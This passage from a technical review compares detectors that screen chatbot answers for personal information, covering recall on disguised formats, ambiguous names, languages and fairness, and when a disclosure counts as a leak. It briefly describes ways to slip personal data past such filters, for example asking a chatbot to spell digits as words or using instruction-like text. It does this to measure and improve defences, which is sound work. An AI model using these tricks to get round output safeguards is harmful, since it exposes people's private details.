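When the clue came first, recall was lower in the 11 other languages OpenAI tested, ranging from 0.715 in Turkish to 0.821 in Korean, compared with 0.956 in English. The English figure differs from the 0.863 above, although both seem to come from the same 1,181 examples, so OpenAI probably counted matches differently in the two tests.

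A clue also has to be near the number. As the "marigold" test showed, Privacy Filter's recall falls as a number gets farther from the earlier sentence that explains it. Hand-written rules have a similar weakness, but with a sharp cut-off, such as Microsoft's limit of 300 characters between a keyword and a card number. Chatbots often present contact details in tables, where the word "phone" may appear only in the heading, far above the last row. Repeating the column heading in each row before running the detector might help.

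### Numbers and addresses in unusual formats

People sometimes write contact details in a way meant to hide them from software, such as using "[dot]" instead of a full stop in an email address. A user could also try to get past a filter by asking the chatbot to spell out a phone number in words. De Bourcy and colleagues tested Privacy Filter on several such formats and on examples that introduce personal information under a misleading description.

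| Change to the text | Examples | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra or odd spaces | 270 | 0.631 | 0.699 |
| Digits as words ("two six eight") | 156 | 0.674 | 0.715 |
| Misleading description | 178 | 0.687 | 0.728 |
| Phonetic alphabet ("charlie oscar") | 115 | 0.694 | 0.273 |
| Line breaks inside the item | 219 | 0.812 | 0.453 |
| Look-alike characters | 247 | 0.907 | 0.824 |
| "[dot]" and similar spellings | 85 | 0.976 | 0.561 |

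When digits are spelled out, Privacy Filter, a neural model, misses about a third of the personal information. It still does much better than a regular expression that looks for digits, which would find nothing. Writing "[dot]" hides very little from Privacy Filter, perhaps because that spelling is so common online. Precision is very low for the phonetic alphabet because the model marks words like "charlie" and "oscar", which are also first names, as people.

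These results give only a rough idea of robustness. The examples are synthetic, and OpenAI didn't report recall on the same items in ordinary formatting, so the table can't show how much of each loss the format caused. Some of the misleading descriptions would fool anyone. One calls a customer's gift card account number "a dice-roll sequence", and a reader who saw only that sentence would have no reason to doubt it.

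An operator can undo some of these disguises before the detector runs by turning number words back into digits and removing stray spaces. This may create new strings that look like phone numbers but aren't. To mask the original text, the program also has to track where each character came from.

### A small detector for 12 kinds of identifier

Hsu and Berlin's detector, published in October 2026, detects only structured identifiers: bank account and routing numbers, card numbers, driver's licences, email and IP addresses, medical licences, passports, patient IDs, phone numbers, social security numbers and tax numbers. It has 141 million parameters, the adjustable values that a neural network learns. The three models they compared it with have between 307 million and 1.4 billion.

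GPT-5 Mini labeled 1.12 million training texts using a detailed definition of each category. The definitions require different amounts of evidence. An email address usually qualifies by its format alone, but an ambiguous string of digits counts as a bank account number only if the text supports that reading, for example by mentioning a payment.

A token classifier on its own needs a high threshold, or it will mark every number with roughly the right format. Hsu and Berlin's whole-text classifier rules out categories that don't fit the text, so their token classifier can use a lower threshold and recover more spans.

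To compare the detectors fairly, Hsu and Berlin ran them all at the same false positive rate. They set each threshold so that a detector wrongly reported a given category in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations from WildChat, a public collection. They then measured recall on two synthetic test sets, AI4Privacy and Nemotron. Recall here means the share of texts containing a category for which the detector reported that category, even if it marked the wrong characters. A dash means the model has no comparable category.

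| Identifier and test set | Hsu and Berlin | NVIDIA GLiNER | GLiNER2-PII | Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address, AI4Privacy | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.990 |
| Phone number, AI4Privacy | 0.904 | 0.808 | 0.935 | 0.948 |
| Card number, AI4Privacy | 0.976 | 0.685 | 0.568 | – |
| Passport number, AI4Privacy | 0.967 | – | 0.825 | – |
| Driver's licence, AI4Privacy | 0.909 | – | 0.723 | – |
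| Social security number, AI4Privacy | 0.923 | 0.494 | – | – |
| Tax number, AI4Privacy | 0.854 | 0.637 | 0.395 | – |
| Phone number, Nemotron | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.915 | 0.866 |
| Tax number, Nemotron | 0.969 | 0.929 | 0.847 | – |

All four models find nearly every email address, but they differ far more on card, social security and tax numbers. The small detector had the highest recall in 11 of the 14 comparisons that Hsu and Berlin could make. They scored these against test sets they had relabelled themselves, which favours a model trained on the same definitions. With the original labels, the detector still had the highest recall in 9 of the 14.

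Its lead was smaller on Nemotron. NVIDIA had trained its GLiNER model on other data from the same collection, which probably helped that model. Privacy Filter did better than the small detector on AI4Privacy's phone numbers and worse on Nemotron's. It is meant to mark only private numbers, whereas Hsu and Berlin's detector also reports organisations' numbers, so some of Privacy Filter's misses may be by design.

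The small detector's recall also varies by language. For card, social security and tax numbers in AI4Privacy's data, it was 1.000 in English and Dutch but about 0.65 in Hindi and Telugu, counting only cases where the old and new labels agree. NVIDIA's model had lower recall than the small detector in both Indian languages.

### The right number in the wrong category

Hsu and Berlin found that when the larger GLiNER models missed an identifier on AI4Privacy, the models had usually detected it but put it in the wrong category. In a Hindi sentence containing the phrase "your income tax number is", NVIDIA GLiNER labelled the number as a bank routing code. In a German request for a 16-digit number to pay diploma fees, NVIDIA GLiNER labelled the number as a tax number and GLiNER2-PII labelled it as a phone number. GLiNER2-PII also labelled the French driver's licence number IP8QGH7J85 as an IP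 address, possibly because it starts with "IP".

A checksum would not have helped with the German example, because the number, 6518154446209804, has a Luhn total of 76, and a valid total must be a multiple of 10. Nine out of ten randomly generated card numbers fail this check, so a detector with a strict checksum can look worse on a synthetic test set than it would on real cards.

A wrong category can do harm if the operator treats categories differently, as many do. If the software masks every item it finds, a card number labelled as a phone number still disappears from the answer. Hsu and Berlin give the example of a system that blocks tax numbers but only logs phone numbers. If its detector labels a tax number as a phone number, the system logs the error-labelled item and the user still receives the tax number. If it labels a plumber's phone number as a tax number, the system blocks the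 answer.

An operator who masks everything the detector flags would hide more personal information than the detector's recall by category suggests, because items assigned to the wrong category are still masked. An operator who sets a separate action for each category needs to know which categories the detector confuses, and a single recall figure doesn't show that. A cautious operator could apply the strictest action to any long number whose category is uncertain, though this would block more harmless answers.

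### When ordinary numbers look personal

Detectors also make the opposite mistake and flag numbers that aren't personal information. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of 1,000 online maths lessons from a US tutoring platform, which had used Presidio and some rules of its own to remove personal information before sharing them. Of the 4,648 redacted messages, 65% contained a redaction of something that wasn't personal information. In one, the software had replaced the answer to an equation, apparently 368000, with a phone number label. In another, it had labelled the decimals in the answer to 9351 ÷ 7 as a driver's licence number. More than 99% of the driver's licence redactions were wrong, as were 93% of the phone number redactions.

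MathEd-PII is a test set of 115,620 messages with 1,995 items of personal information. The original details had been redacted and were no longer available, so the researchers had a language model infer what each redaction had covered and write a realistic substitute. They checked samples of its output and revised the instructions.

On this test set, the better of two standard Presidio configurations had 74.7% recall but only 25.4% precision, for an F1 of 0.379. The best large language model, Gemini 3 Pro, reached an F1 of 0.821 with a "segment-aware" prompt, which indicates whether each message belongs to a mathematical part of the lesson. Its recall was close to Presidio's, at 76.4%, but its precision was much higher, at 88.8%.

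Zhou and colleagues found the mathematical parts by giving each message a density score. They counted each maths word as 1, each maths phrase as 1.5 and each expression, such as an equation, as 2, then divided the total by the number of words and symbols in the message. A five-word message with one equation and no maths vocabulary scores 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. Any message above 0.05 starts a maths segment, which grows to include neighbouring messages on similar subjects. These segments made up 36.6% of the text but contained 55.5% of the platform's false redactions. The 55.5% figure is inflated because they tuned the thresholds to capture as many false redactions as possible, but false redactions were more concentrated in maths segments than correct ones at every setting they tried.

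Almost all of the improvement over Presidio came from using a large language model, which can usually tell an equation from a phone number without being told to. The segment labels added little. Gemini 3 Pro already had an F1 of 0.818 with a basic prompt that just lists the categories and asks for all the PII, and a prompt warning it about maths lowered this to 0.796. The segment labels helped GPT-5.2 a little more than Gemini, raising its F1 from 0.732 to 0.758. A language model also helped create the labels used to score the detectors, which may have favoured detectors that use language models.

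Presidio's low score is mostly due to false alarms for dates. It raised 3,386 of them, 78% of all its false alarms, in a test set with three real dates. Leaving dates out would raise its F1 from 0.379 to about 0.67. Zhou and colleagues attribute the date errors to mathematical notation, such as fractions. That is probably right for many of them, but Presidio's date category also covers relative dates and periods of time, so words like "tomorrow" may have contributed. An operator of a maths chatbot could switch the category off, but real birth dates would then get through.

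False alarms of this kind can ruin a chatbot's answers. If a student asks for 9351 ÷ 7 and gets a driver's licence label instead of the decimals, the student loses part of the answer and no one's privacy is better protected. MathEd-PII is a good test of whether a detector leaves such numbers alone, but a poor test of whether it finds real personal numbers, because the dataset contains only two phone numbers and two driver's licences. Of its 1,995 personal items, 1,424 are people's names.

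## Why names and postal addresses are missed

A phone number consists of digits, and an email address needs an @ sign, but a name can be almost any word. "Will" and "Grace" are ordinary English words, and "Jordan" is also a country. A detector has to use the rest of the sentence to determine whether the word refers to a person. Postal addresses have more structure, usually a number and a street, but the order varies between countries, and many streets share their names with people, trees or towns.

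### Names have no fixed form

*Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compares regular expressions with three designs that use a trained model, on 100 documents containing 900 personal items. The regular expressions found every email address, phone number, date of birth and postal address, but none of the 100 names of people listed as references. They did find the names of the documents' main subjects, presumably because those appeared in a predictable place. The three designs with a model found all 900 items.

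A list of known names helps, but no list has every name, and a match doesn't show whether "Will" is a man or the first word of a question. *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes* (2020) examines the mistakes of a system that found 99.1% of the personal information in a set of hospital records. The system missed nine names, not counting initials and similar fragments, and all nine were also dictionary words, such as "Guy" in "saw Guy in PT".

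Hand-written rules can also fail on ordinary names. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) describes a tool that removed names from job applications before scoring and sorting them. Its rule looked for a run of words that each passed a test. A middle initial failed the test, so the tool found no name in "Ada K. Lovelace". After the developers fixed this, the tool removed 96.6% of the surnames in 300 CVs.

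The surrounding sentence can matter more than the name. *Behind the Mask* (Mansfield, Paullada and Howell, 2022) tested three detectors, Amazon's, Google's and Presidio, on thousands of names inserted into 32 sentences from customer service chats. The average miss rate ranged from 6% for the easiest sentence to 100% for the hardest. The detectors missed 7 to 13% of the full names of members of the US Congress, but 25 to 37% of first names taken from New York birth records. Names are harder to detect when a chatbot uses only the first name, as people do in conversation.

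*In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Lim and colleagues, 2023) tested nine detectors on hospital notes and found that recall fell as notes got longer and included more people. Two of the hardest notes had names scattered through long lists of medication, with hardly any sentences around them. Chatbots often write lists too, so detectors may also miss names in a staff directory or a table of contacts.

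### AmBench

*Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) introduces AmBench, a test built from real names that look like the names of other things. For instance, the surname Adomite resembles adamite, a mineral.

The researchers searched large collections of names, including those of about 1.5 million people in the public database Wikidata and more than two million surnames from the genealogy site Ancestry. They looked for names that differ by exactly one letter from the name of a place, company, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. They then dropped any that Wikidata also lists as something other than a person, so that each remaining name had only one correct reading. This left just over 12,000 names.

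GPT-4o wrote two-sentence snippets with a gap that either a person or a thing could fill. Two people checked the snippets, and the researchers kept five for each of the five types of name. They then put every name into the five snippets for its type, which gave about 60,000 test cases. For comparison, they used the 200 most popular US first names of the past century.

The experiment tested 12 language models and two specialised tools, the open-source NER model Flair and the commercial detector PrivateAI. Each language model received a prompt asking for all the personal information in each snippet. The table shows recall, with the ambiguous names grouped by what they resemble.

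| Model or tool | Place | Company | Syndrome | Mineral | Bacterium | Average | Popular names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.996 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.993 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.865 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.991 |
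| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.987 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.970 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.992 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.974 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.962 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.981 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.962 |
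| Flair | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.965 |
| PrivateAI | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.995 |

Pham and colleagues summarise the result as a 20–40% drop in recall compared with more recognisable names. Averages for individual models vary more widely: Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 49 percentage points and Llama 3.1 8B only 9, though Llama was also the worst at popular names and sometimes reported names that weren't in the text. Flair, a much smaller and older kind of model, did better than seven of the 12 language models.

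Some of these errors would do no harm. DeepSeek R1 labelled 54% of the company-like names as organisations, so an operator who also masks organisations would still hide them. The mineral-like names are a bigger problem because GPT-4o left 84% of them out of its results. Results for the same name also sometimes varied between snippets, even though the snippets for each type were very similar.

AmBench is deliberately difficult, and some of its snippets contain almost no clue that the name belongs to a person. In one mineral snippet, the writer "quietly reflected on" the name, and the next sentence mentions only "the subject". The researchers asked 204 people to classify a selection of names that the models often got wrong. Participants recognised only 66% of the human names as people, and only 33% of the mineral-like ones. They also mistook 40% of real places, companies and other things for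 people. The place snippets are fairer, because they refer to the person as "she", and most models did well on them.

The averages show that a near-perfect score on popular names is weak evidence of how well a detector finds unusual ones, but they don't estimate how many names it would miss in everyday answers. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better, since later generations in the study mostly had higher recall than earlier ones.

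Telling the models to watch for unusual names helped a little, raising GPT-5-mini's average from 0.82 to 0.86. Adding an example very similar to the test raised it to 0.93, but an operator wouldn't normally know which example to give. Pham and colleagues also found that text resembling an instruction can make a language model more likely to leave an ambiguous name in its output.

Usernames can be even harder to recognise. The same researchers collected 4,408 Reddit usernames that look like ordinary phrases, such as "too-old-for-this". GPT-5-mini found 37% of them, compared with 87% of the names of Reddit's most active accounts.

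### Names in real police reports

*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) tested name removal on real documents. California requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a police report with names and mentions of race removed. The researchers built bc2, a program that uses GPT-4.1 to remove this information, and compared it with other tools on 1,067 police narratives. The table shows how many narratives still contained at least one name afterwards.

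| Tool | Narratives with a name left |
|---|---|
| None | 97.8% |
| Presidio | 71.3% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 66.6% |
| GABRIEL, an OpenAI tool, with GPT-5.4 | 22.8% |
| bc2 | 2.1% |

The figures for Presidio and Privacy Filter look so bad partly because a single missed name counts against a whole narrative, and some narratives ran to thousands of words. If each narrative mentioned names 30 times and misses were independent, a detector with 96.4% recall would miss at least one mention in about two thirds of narratives. Privacy Filter is also meant to mark only private people, so it may have left in some police officers' names by design.

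Unlike in AmBench, the large language models did much better than the small detectors here. A police report usually makes clear which names belong to people, and a large model can use that context. The comparison favours bc2, though, because its developers wrote its instructions for police reports and improved them using the same narratives. Before those improvements, bc2 left a name in 11.1% of narratives, still the best result apart from its final version. GPT-5.5 checked the output for missed names, and the researchers used a sample of human judgements to correct for its errors.

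Detectors also miss names in ordinary conversation. In the maths tutoring transcripts described earlier, Zhou and colleagues found 159 names that the platform's Presidio-based software had failed to remove. A detector can therefore miss names even when it flags too many numbers, as this one did.

### Postal addresses

The clue test that de Bourcy and colleagues ran on Privacy Filter also covered addresses and names.

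| | No clue | Clue before | Clue after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address, recall | 0.214 | 0.414 | 0.368 |
| Address, precision | 0.821 | 0.989 | 0.940 |
| Name, recall | 0.885 | 0.994 | 0.955 |

Privacy Filter missed 59% of private addresses even when the preceding words indicated that one would follow, a far higher miss rate than for any other category with such a clue. It found nearly all the names, which suggests that it has little trouble with names in short, simple sentences.

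Because precision on addresses was high, the model probably either left many of them unmarked or, if OpenAI counted tokens rather than spans, marked only parts of them. If it had marked most addresses with slightly wrong boundaries, an exact-match scorer would have counted each one as both a miss and a false alarm, which would have lowered precision. An operator could adjust the decoder to start address spans more readily, and the high precision leaves room for some extra false alarms.

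An address is also difficult to detect because parts such as "27", "Row" and "Eastbrook" are harmless until they appear together, and the town alone may be worth keeping in an answer. Privacy Filter's definition also requires the address to belong to a private person. A shop and a house can have addresses of the same form, so the model has to infer from the rest of the text whether the address is private.

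Uppala tested Privacy Filter on a wider range of data and found the same broad division between items with a regular form and those without one. The table gives the average exact-span F1 for each type, and its lowest and highest scores on the five English datasets that the paper reports separately.

| Type | Average F1 | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Postal address | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
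| Phone number | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Email address | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.98 |

The published averages don't match the scores on the five listed datasets. For names, the five scores average 0.57, so the published 0.40 must either include other data or contain an error. It may include encyclopedia text in several languages, on which Privacy Filter did very badly. Across only the five datasets, addresses average 0.52, names 0.57, phone numbers 0.67 and email addresses 0.71. Names and addresses are still the weakest of the four types, but the gap is smaller than in the published averages.

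Scores also vary widely within each type. Privacy Filter scored 0.85 for addresses on one synthetic collection and 0.30 on a set of customer support messages. An operator can't use either score to predict how well it would detect addresses in a chatbot's answers.

### Results by language and script

In OpenAI's own tests, Privacy Filter did fairly well in many languages. On PII-Masking-300k, the public dataset behind its headline score, its recall was 93.7% in Dutch and between 95.9% and 96.9% in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. De Bourcy and colleagues then generated similar examples in 13 other languages, where recall ranged from 80.1% in Hausa to 93.1% in Portuguese.

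Uppala's scores are much lower. They come from MultiCoNER, a collection of encyclopedic text in 12 languages, and cover only people's names. The next table compares the two sets of F1 scores for the languages they share.

| Language | OpenAI's synthetic tests, all categories | Encyclopedic text, names only |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| German | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| French | 0.93 | 0.25 |
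| Spanish | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| Portuguese | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Italian | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| Hindi | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Bengali | 0.86 | 0.20 |

The names-only scores by script were 0.27 for Devanagari, 0.21 for the Latin alphabet, 0.20 for Bengali, 0.14 for Chinese characters, 0.04 for Arabic script and 0.03 for Cyrillic. Uppala concludes that Privacy Filter fails on non-Latin scripts and advises against using it for them.

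That conclusion is too strong. Only one language represents each non-Latin script, such as Farsi for Arabic script and Ukrainian for Cyrillic. Hindi did better than the Latin average, while Italian and Portuguese did almost as badly as Farsi. In OpenAI's tests, Privacy Filter scored 0.90 in Russian and 0.88 in both Urdu and Arabic, so it can at least partly handle Cyrillic and Arabic script.

The type of text probably explains much of the difference. Encyclopedias mostly write about public figures, and Privacy Filter is meant to leave their names alone. Its recall was only 28% in the English part of MultiCoNER, as one would expect if it was skipping famous people. But this doesn't explain why it did so much worse in Italian than in English. Uppala checked whether the model was splitting words in some languages into more tokens, which might make names harder to recognise, but Hindi scored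 far higher than Farsi even though its words were split into more tokens. The most likely remaining cause is a shortage of training data in some languages.

OpenAI's scores may also overstate performance on names, because they include email addresses and phone numbers, which look much the same in any language. A company with Ukrainian customers would learn more from testing on a few hundred of its own messages, with the names marked by hand, than from either set of scores.

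### Whose names detectors miss

De Bourcy and colleagues warn that Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names and names that follow regional conventions. Other researchers have measured this kind of gap in other detectors.

In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) replaced the personal details in English hospital notes with invented ones typical of different countries and languages. They trained several models on notes with US details, then tested them on notes with details from Mandarin, Spanish, Hindi, French and Bengali settings, all written in the Latin alphabet. The table shows recall for BERT, a small language model often used for tagging text, and for Llama 3.3 70B, a large model that they prompted rather than trained.

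| Model | US English | Mandarin | Spanish | Hindi | French | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on US details | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| BERT, trained on varied details | – | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

BERT missed about 1% of US details but 17 to 25% of the others. The second row shows the results after training it on details from several settings, always leaving out the one being tested. The gap almost disappeared, so the model seems to have learned to rely more on the sentence and less on whether a name looked familiar. Llama had no such gap, but it masked too much, with a precision of about 0.75 on US details.

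These figures cover addresses, phone numbers and hospital names as well as people's names, so names alone may not account for the whole drop. The invented details came from a software library with short lists for some languages, so they vary less than real ones. When Zambare and colleagues looked only at names, results for men's and women's names generally differed by less than five percentage points.

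In an earlier study of names alone, Xiao and colleagues filled 100 hospital note templates with names from 16 groups, producing 116,160 mentions. Most of the nine detectors had statistically significant differences in recall between names associated with White, Black, Asian and Hispanic Americans. On average, the detectors had higher recall for very rare names associated with White people than for more common names associated with Asian people, so rarity can't be the only cause.

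The detectors missed the names An Dizon and An Son most often, because "An" is also an English article. "Cleveland", a first name associated with Black men, was also among the hardest to detect. Xiao and colleagues then tested only first names with another English meaning, such as Faith, Prince and Young, and mostly found the same ranking of ethnic groups as before. Double meanings made names harder to detect in every group but didn't explain the gaps between groups.

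More varied training data also helped here. Training the open-source detector spaCy on clinical text with names from all 16 groups raised its recall from 62% to 95%. Training it with only popular names raised recall to 74% but widened the gap between ethnic groups.

Mansfield and colleagues found the largest single gap. Google's detector missed 51.2% of first names associated with Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, compared with 18.6% of equally common names associated with White Americans. They summarised such gaps with a measure that averages how far each group's miss rate is from the overall rate. The overall rate here was 28.6%, which gives

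(|51.2 − 28.6| + |18.6 − 28.6|) / 2 = 16.3 percentage points.

For Presidio, the difference between the same two groups was small (29.2% against 25.8%) and not statistically significant. The pattern also varied by group, and in another sample Google's detector missed fewer Hispanic names than White ones. The companies have had more than four years to change their products, so these figures are a reason to test current versions but can't show which is fairest now.

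### How this differs from bias in toxicity filters

Toxicity filters also treat groups unequally, but they are best known for false alarms rather than misses. They over-flag harmless text that mentions certain identities or uses certain dialects, such as African American English. In early tests, for example, Perspective gave a high score to "I am a gay man." The measure that Mansfield and colleagues used for names comes from research on toxicity classifiers, where Lucas Dixon and colleagues (2018) applied it to both false alarms and misses.

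The two errors harm people in different ways. If a toxicity filter blocks a chatbot's answer to a teenager who asks about coming out as gay, it suppresses legitimate speech. If a PII detector masks Helen Marsh's name but leaves An Dizon's visible, it fails to protect Dizon, who probably isn't in the conversation and so can't object.

Making both filters more sensitive would therefore have opposite effects on fairness. The PII detector would probably find more of the names it misses, but also mask more ordinary words. The toxicity filter would block even more harmless answers about the groups it already over-flags. To check for these problems, an operator should compare the PII detector's recall on names across groups, and the toxicity filter's false positive rate on harmless text about each group or in its dialect.

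## Deciding whether a disclosure is a leak

Even if a detector marks every name and number in an answer correctly, the operator still has to decide whether the answer is a leak.

Take the sentence "Her number is 555 0142." A PII detector should mark the same eight characters each time the sentence appears, but the sentence isn't always a leak. (North American phone companies reserve numbers like this one for fiction, so suppose that it is an ordinary number.)

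| Situation | Is it a leak? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to order flowers, and the florist lists the number on her shop's website | No | She published it for customers |
| A user asks for his sister's number, which is in the contact list he has connected to the chatbot | No | He already has it |
| A user asks for the number of a woman he saw on a train, and the chatbot finds it in a stolen customer file | Yes | It is private, and she didn't give it to him |
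| The chatbot has no number for the woman and makes one up | Not of her number | It may belong to somebody else |

A program that reads only the answer has to treat all four cases alike. If it blocks the sentence, the florist loses a customer and the brother can't call his sister, but if it doesn't, a stranger can call the woman from the train.

### What the text leaves open

A checker given only the chatbot's answer can't determine whether a number in it belongs to a real person or a fictional character, though the user's request usually makes this clear. It also may not be able to identify who "her" refers to in the answer, because the person's name could be several messages back.

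Invented values are harder to deal with, because language models can make up a phone number as fluently as they repeat a real one. If 40% of the possible numbers in an area are in use, about 40% of randomly invented numbers will still reach someone. A made-up address for a real person doesn't disclose where that person lives, but it could send an angry visitor to another family's home.

An operator can search for the number in the conversation, the system prompt, and any stored notes or retrieved documents the model was given. A match shows a likely source. If there is no match, the model either memorised the number or invented it, and the operator can't tell which from the answer. Treating unmatched numbers as suspect would be reasonable, though it would also flag well-known numbers that the model remembers correctly, such as a national helpline's.

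Knowing where a chatbot got a phone number doesn't always show whose number it is. Chatbots gave out Fernando's number as a pharmacy's or a clinic's, and a web page with the same mistake would have seemed to confirm it.

The hardest thing to establish is who is asking. Giving a blood test result to the patient is fine, but giving it to the patient's employer is a serious leak. A chatbot may have a record of which account is logged in, but it usually can't check a claim like "I'm her sister".

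### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity helps with such cases. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the view that privacy is respected when information flows according to the norms of a particular social setting, which depend on the roles and relationships of the people involved. On this view, a phone number or a diagnosis is neither private nor public in itself. A doctor may pass a diagnosis to a specialist treating the same patient, but sending it to the patient's bank would break the norms of medicine.

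We can apply the theory by describing who the information is about, who passes it on, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. The florist's case differs from that of the woman on the train mainly in the terms. The florist offered her number to anyone who might buy flowers, while the woman gave hers to a company so that it could deliver a parcel.

The theory also explains why information can be public and still leak. Matt Novak's phone number was in a public PDF that few people had reason to open. A chatbot that gives the number to anyone who types his name has moved it into a different setting with far more readers.

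Contextual integrity doesn't supply the norms, and people disagree about them. They would disagree, for example, about whether it is acceptable for a landlord to look up an applicant's previous address. Guard models also differ in what they count as disclosure. The theory is most useful to an operator as a list of the information a checker needs. The answer alone shows what kind of information it contains and perhaps whom it is about, but seldom who is receiving it or on what terms.

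### Context and toxicity

Toxicity depends on context too. A chatbot might quote a racist insult because a history student asked what a 1930s leaflet said, and the answer wouldn't insult anyone. Some groups have also reclaimed slurs used against them, so a word can be friendly between two members of the group but abusive from an outsider. Words that are usually harmless can also be threatening. "I hope your daughter likes her new school" is kind when a neighbour says it, but it can frighten a parent who hears it from a stranger.

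The wording of an answer usually gives much better evidence of toxicity than of a leak. Most people would call "Read the manual, you useless clown" an insult without seeing the rest of the conversation, and they would usually be right. If the answer is only quoting the insult, the text often shows this with quotation marks or a phrase such as "the leaflet said". Readers could not tell from "Her number is 555 0142" alone whether it is a leak, because a private number looks just like a shop's. Training on more labelled answers can therefore improve a toxicity filter a good deal, but a leak checker also needs information from outside the answer.

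### Whether the question calls for the information

The user's question is the easiest outside information to supply. Two groups of researchers have tested whether models can identify which personal details in a user's prompt are needed to answer it, so that the rest can be removed before the prompt reaches another company's model. The same judgement would help detect leaks in answers. If a user asks for a shop's opening hours and the chatbot adds the owner's home address, the address is suspicious because the user didn't ask for it.

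*PII-Bench* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2025) has 2,842 test samples covering 55 subcategories of personal information. Each sample has a description of one or more people, a question, and a list of the details needed to answer it. If the question is whether a candidate would suit a research job, for example, the answer depends on her education and work history but not on her phone number. A language model wrote the samples and human annotators checked them. The table shows F1 scores on descriptions of one person.

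| Task | GPT-4o | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Find all the personal information | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Pick out what the question needs | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Pick out what the question needs from a list of candidate items | 0.84 | – |

Shen and colleagues conclude that models are adequate at finding personal information but poor at judging which of it is needed to answer a question. Poor judgement may be only part of the problem. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a list of items to choose from (last row), its score rose from 0.63 to 0.84, which closed about two thirds of the gap with humans. The human participants had also marked all the personal information before choosing. Without the list, GPT-4o may therefore have lost many points because it missed items or didn't copy their exact wording.

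The measure also penalizes single mistakes heavily, because answering a question requires only about two of the roughly eight personal items in a description. A model that picks one right item and one wrong one scores 0.5. In a harder test that combined five descriptions, with about 51 personal items in total, GPT-4o scored 0.57 and humans scored 0.92. Shen and colleagues ran these tests in early 2025, and newer models probably do better.

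Masking would make answers much less useful only if it hid details the question needs, so judging relevance well would avoid most of the loss. When the researchers masked all the personal information in 200 descriptions, GPT-4o's answers scored 0.52 for usefulness, where 1 is the score without masking. When they masked only what the question didn't need, the answers scored 0.89, and 83% of the personal information was still hidden.

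In *CAPID*, Ponomarenko, Abedini and colleagues (2026) argue that the questions in PII-Bench point too directly to the details needed to answer them, and they use vaguer questions instead. In one example, a warehouse supervisor with back pain mentions a home town and two children, then asks how to feel less tired after long shifts. Only the job and the back pain matter to the answer.

CAPID trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on 2,107 synthetic examples to find personal items in a passage and judge whether each is relevant to the user's question. It compared this model with GPT-4.1-mini, which received only instructions. On 150 real Reddit posts, the trained model judged relevance with an accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for GPT-4.1-mini. On synthetic passages similar to the training data, the trained model reached 0.93 and GPT-4.1-mini 0.84. These accuracies count only the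 items that a model found. They also look better than they are, because about two thirds of the personal items in CAPID's synthetic data are irrelevant to the question, and a program that called every item irrelevant would have an accuracy of about 0.67 on data with that mix.

People also sometimes find it hard to judge relevance. For instance, they may need to know immigration law to decide whether a question about moving to Japan depends on the writer's age. This is partly why the researchers wrote their own questions for 100 of the 150 Reddit posts.

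Relevance can't settle whether an answer is a leak, even if a model judges it well. When a user asks where Helen Marsh lives, her address is the one detail needed to answer, but giving it out is still wrong. In CAPID, names and codes such as ID numbers were almost never relevant because the questions asked for advice, but a stranger's phone number becomes relevant when someone asks a chatbot for it.

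### Exact matching and language model judges

Researchers who plant a phone number in a document can test whether a chatbot discloses it by searching the answer for that number. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tested 24 models this way, using legal and medical documents filled with synthetic personal details. It also used an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to decide whether an answer discloses private information, including in reworded or implied form. The two methods agreed on 94.3% of the answers.

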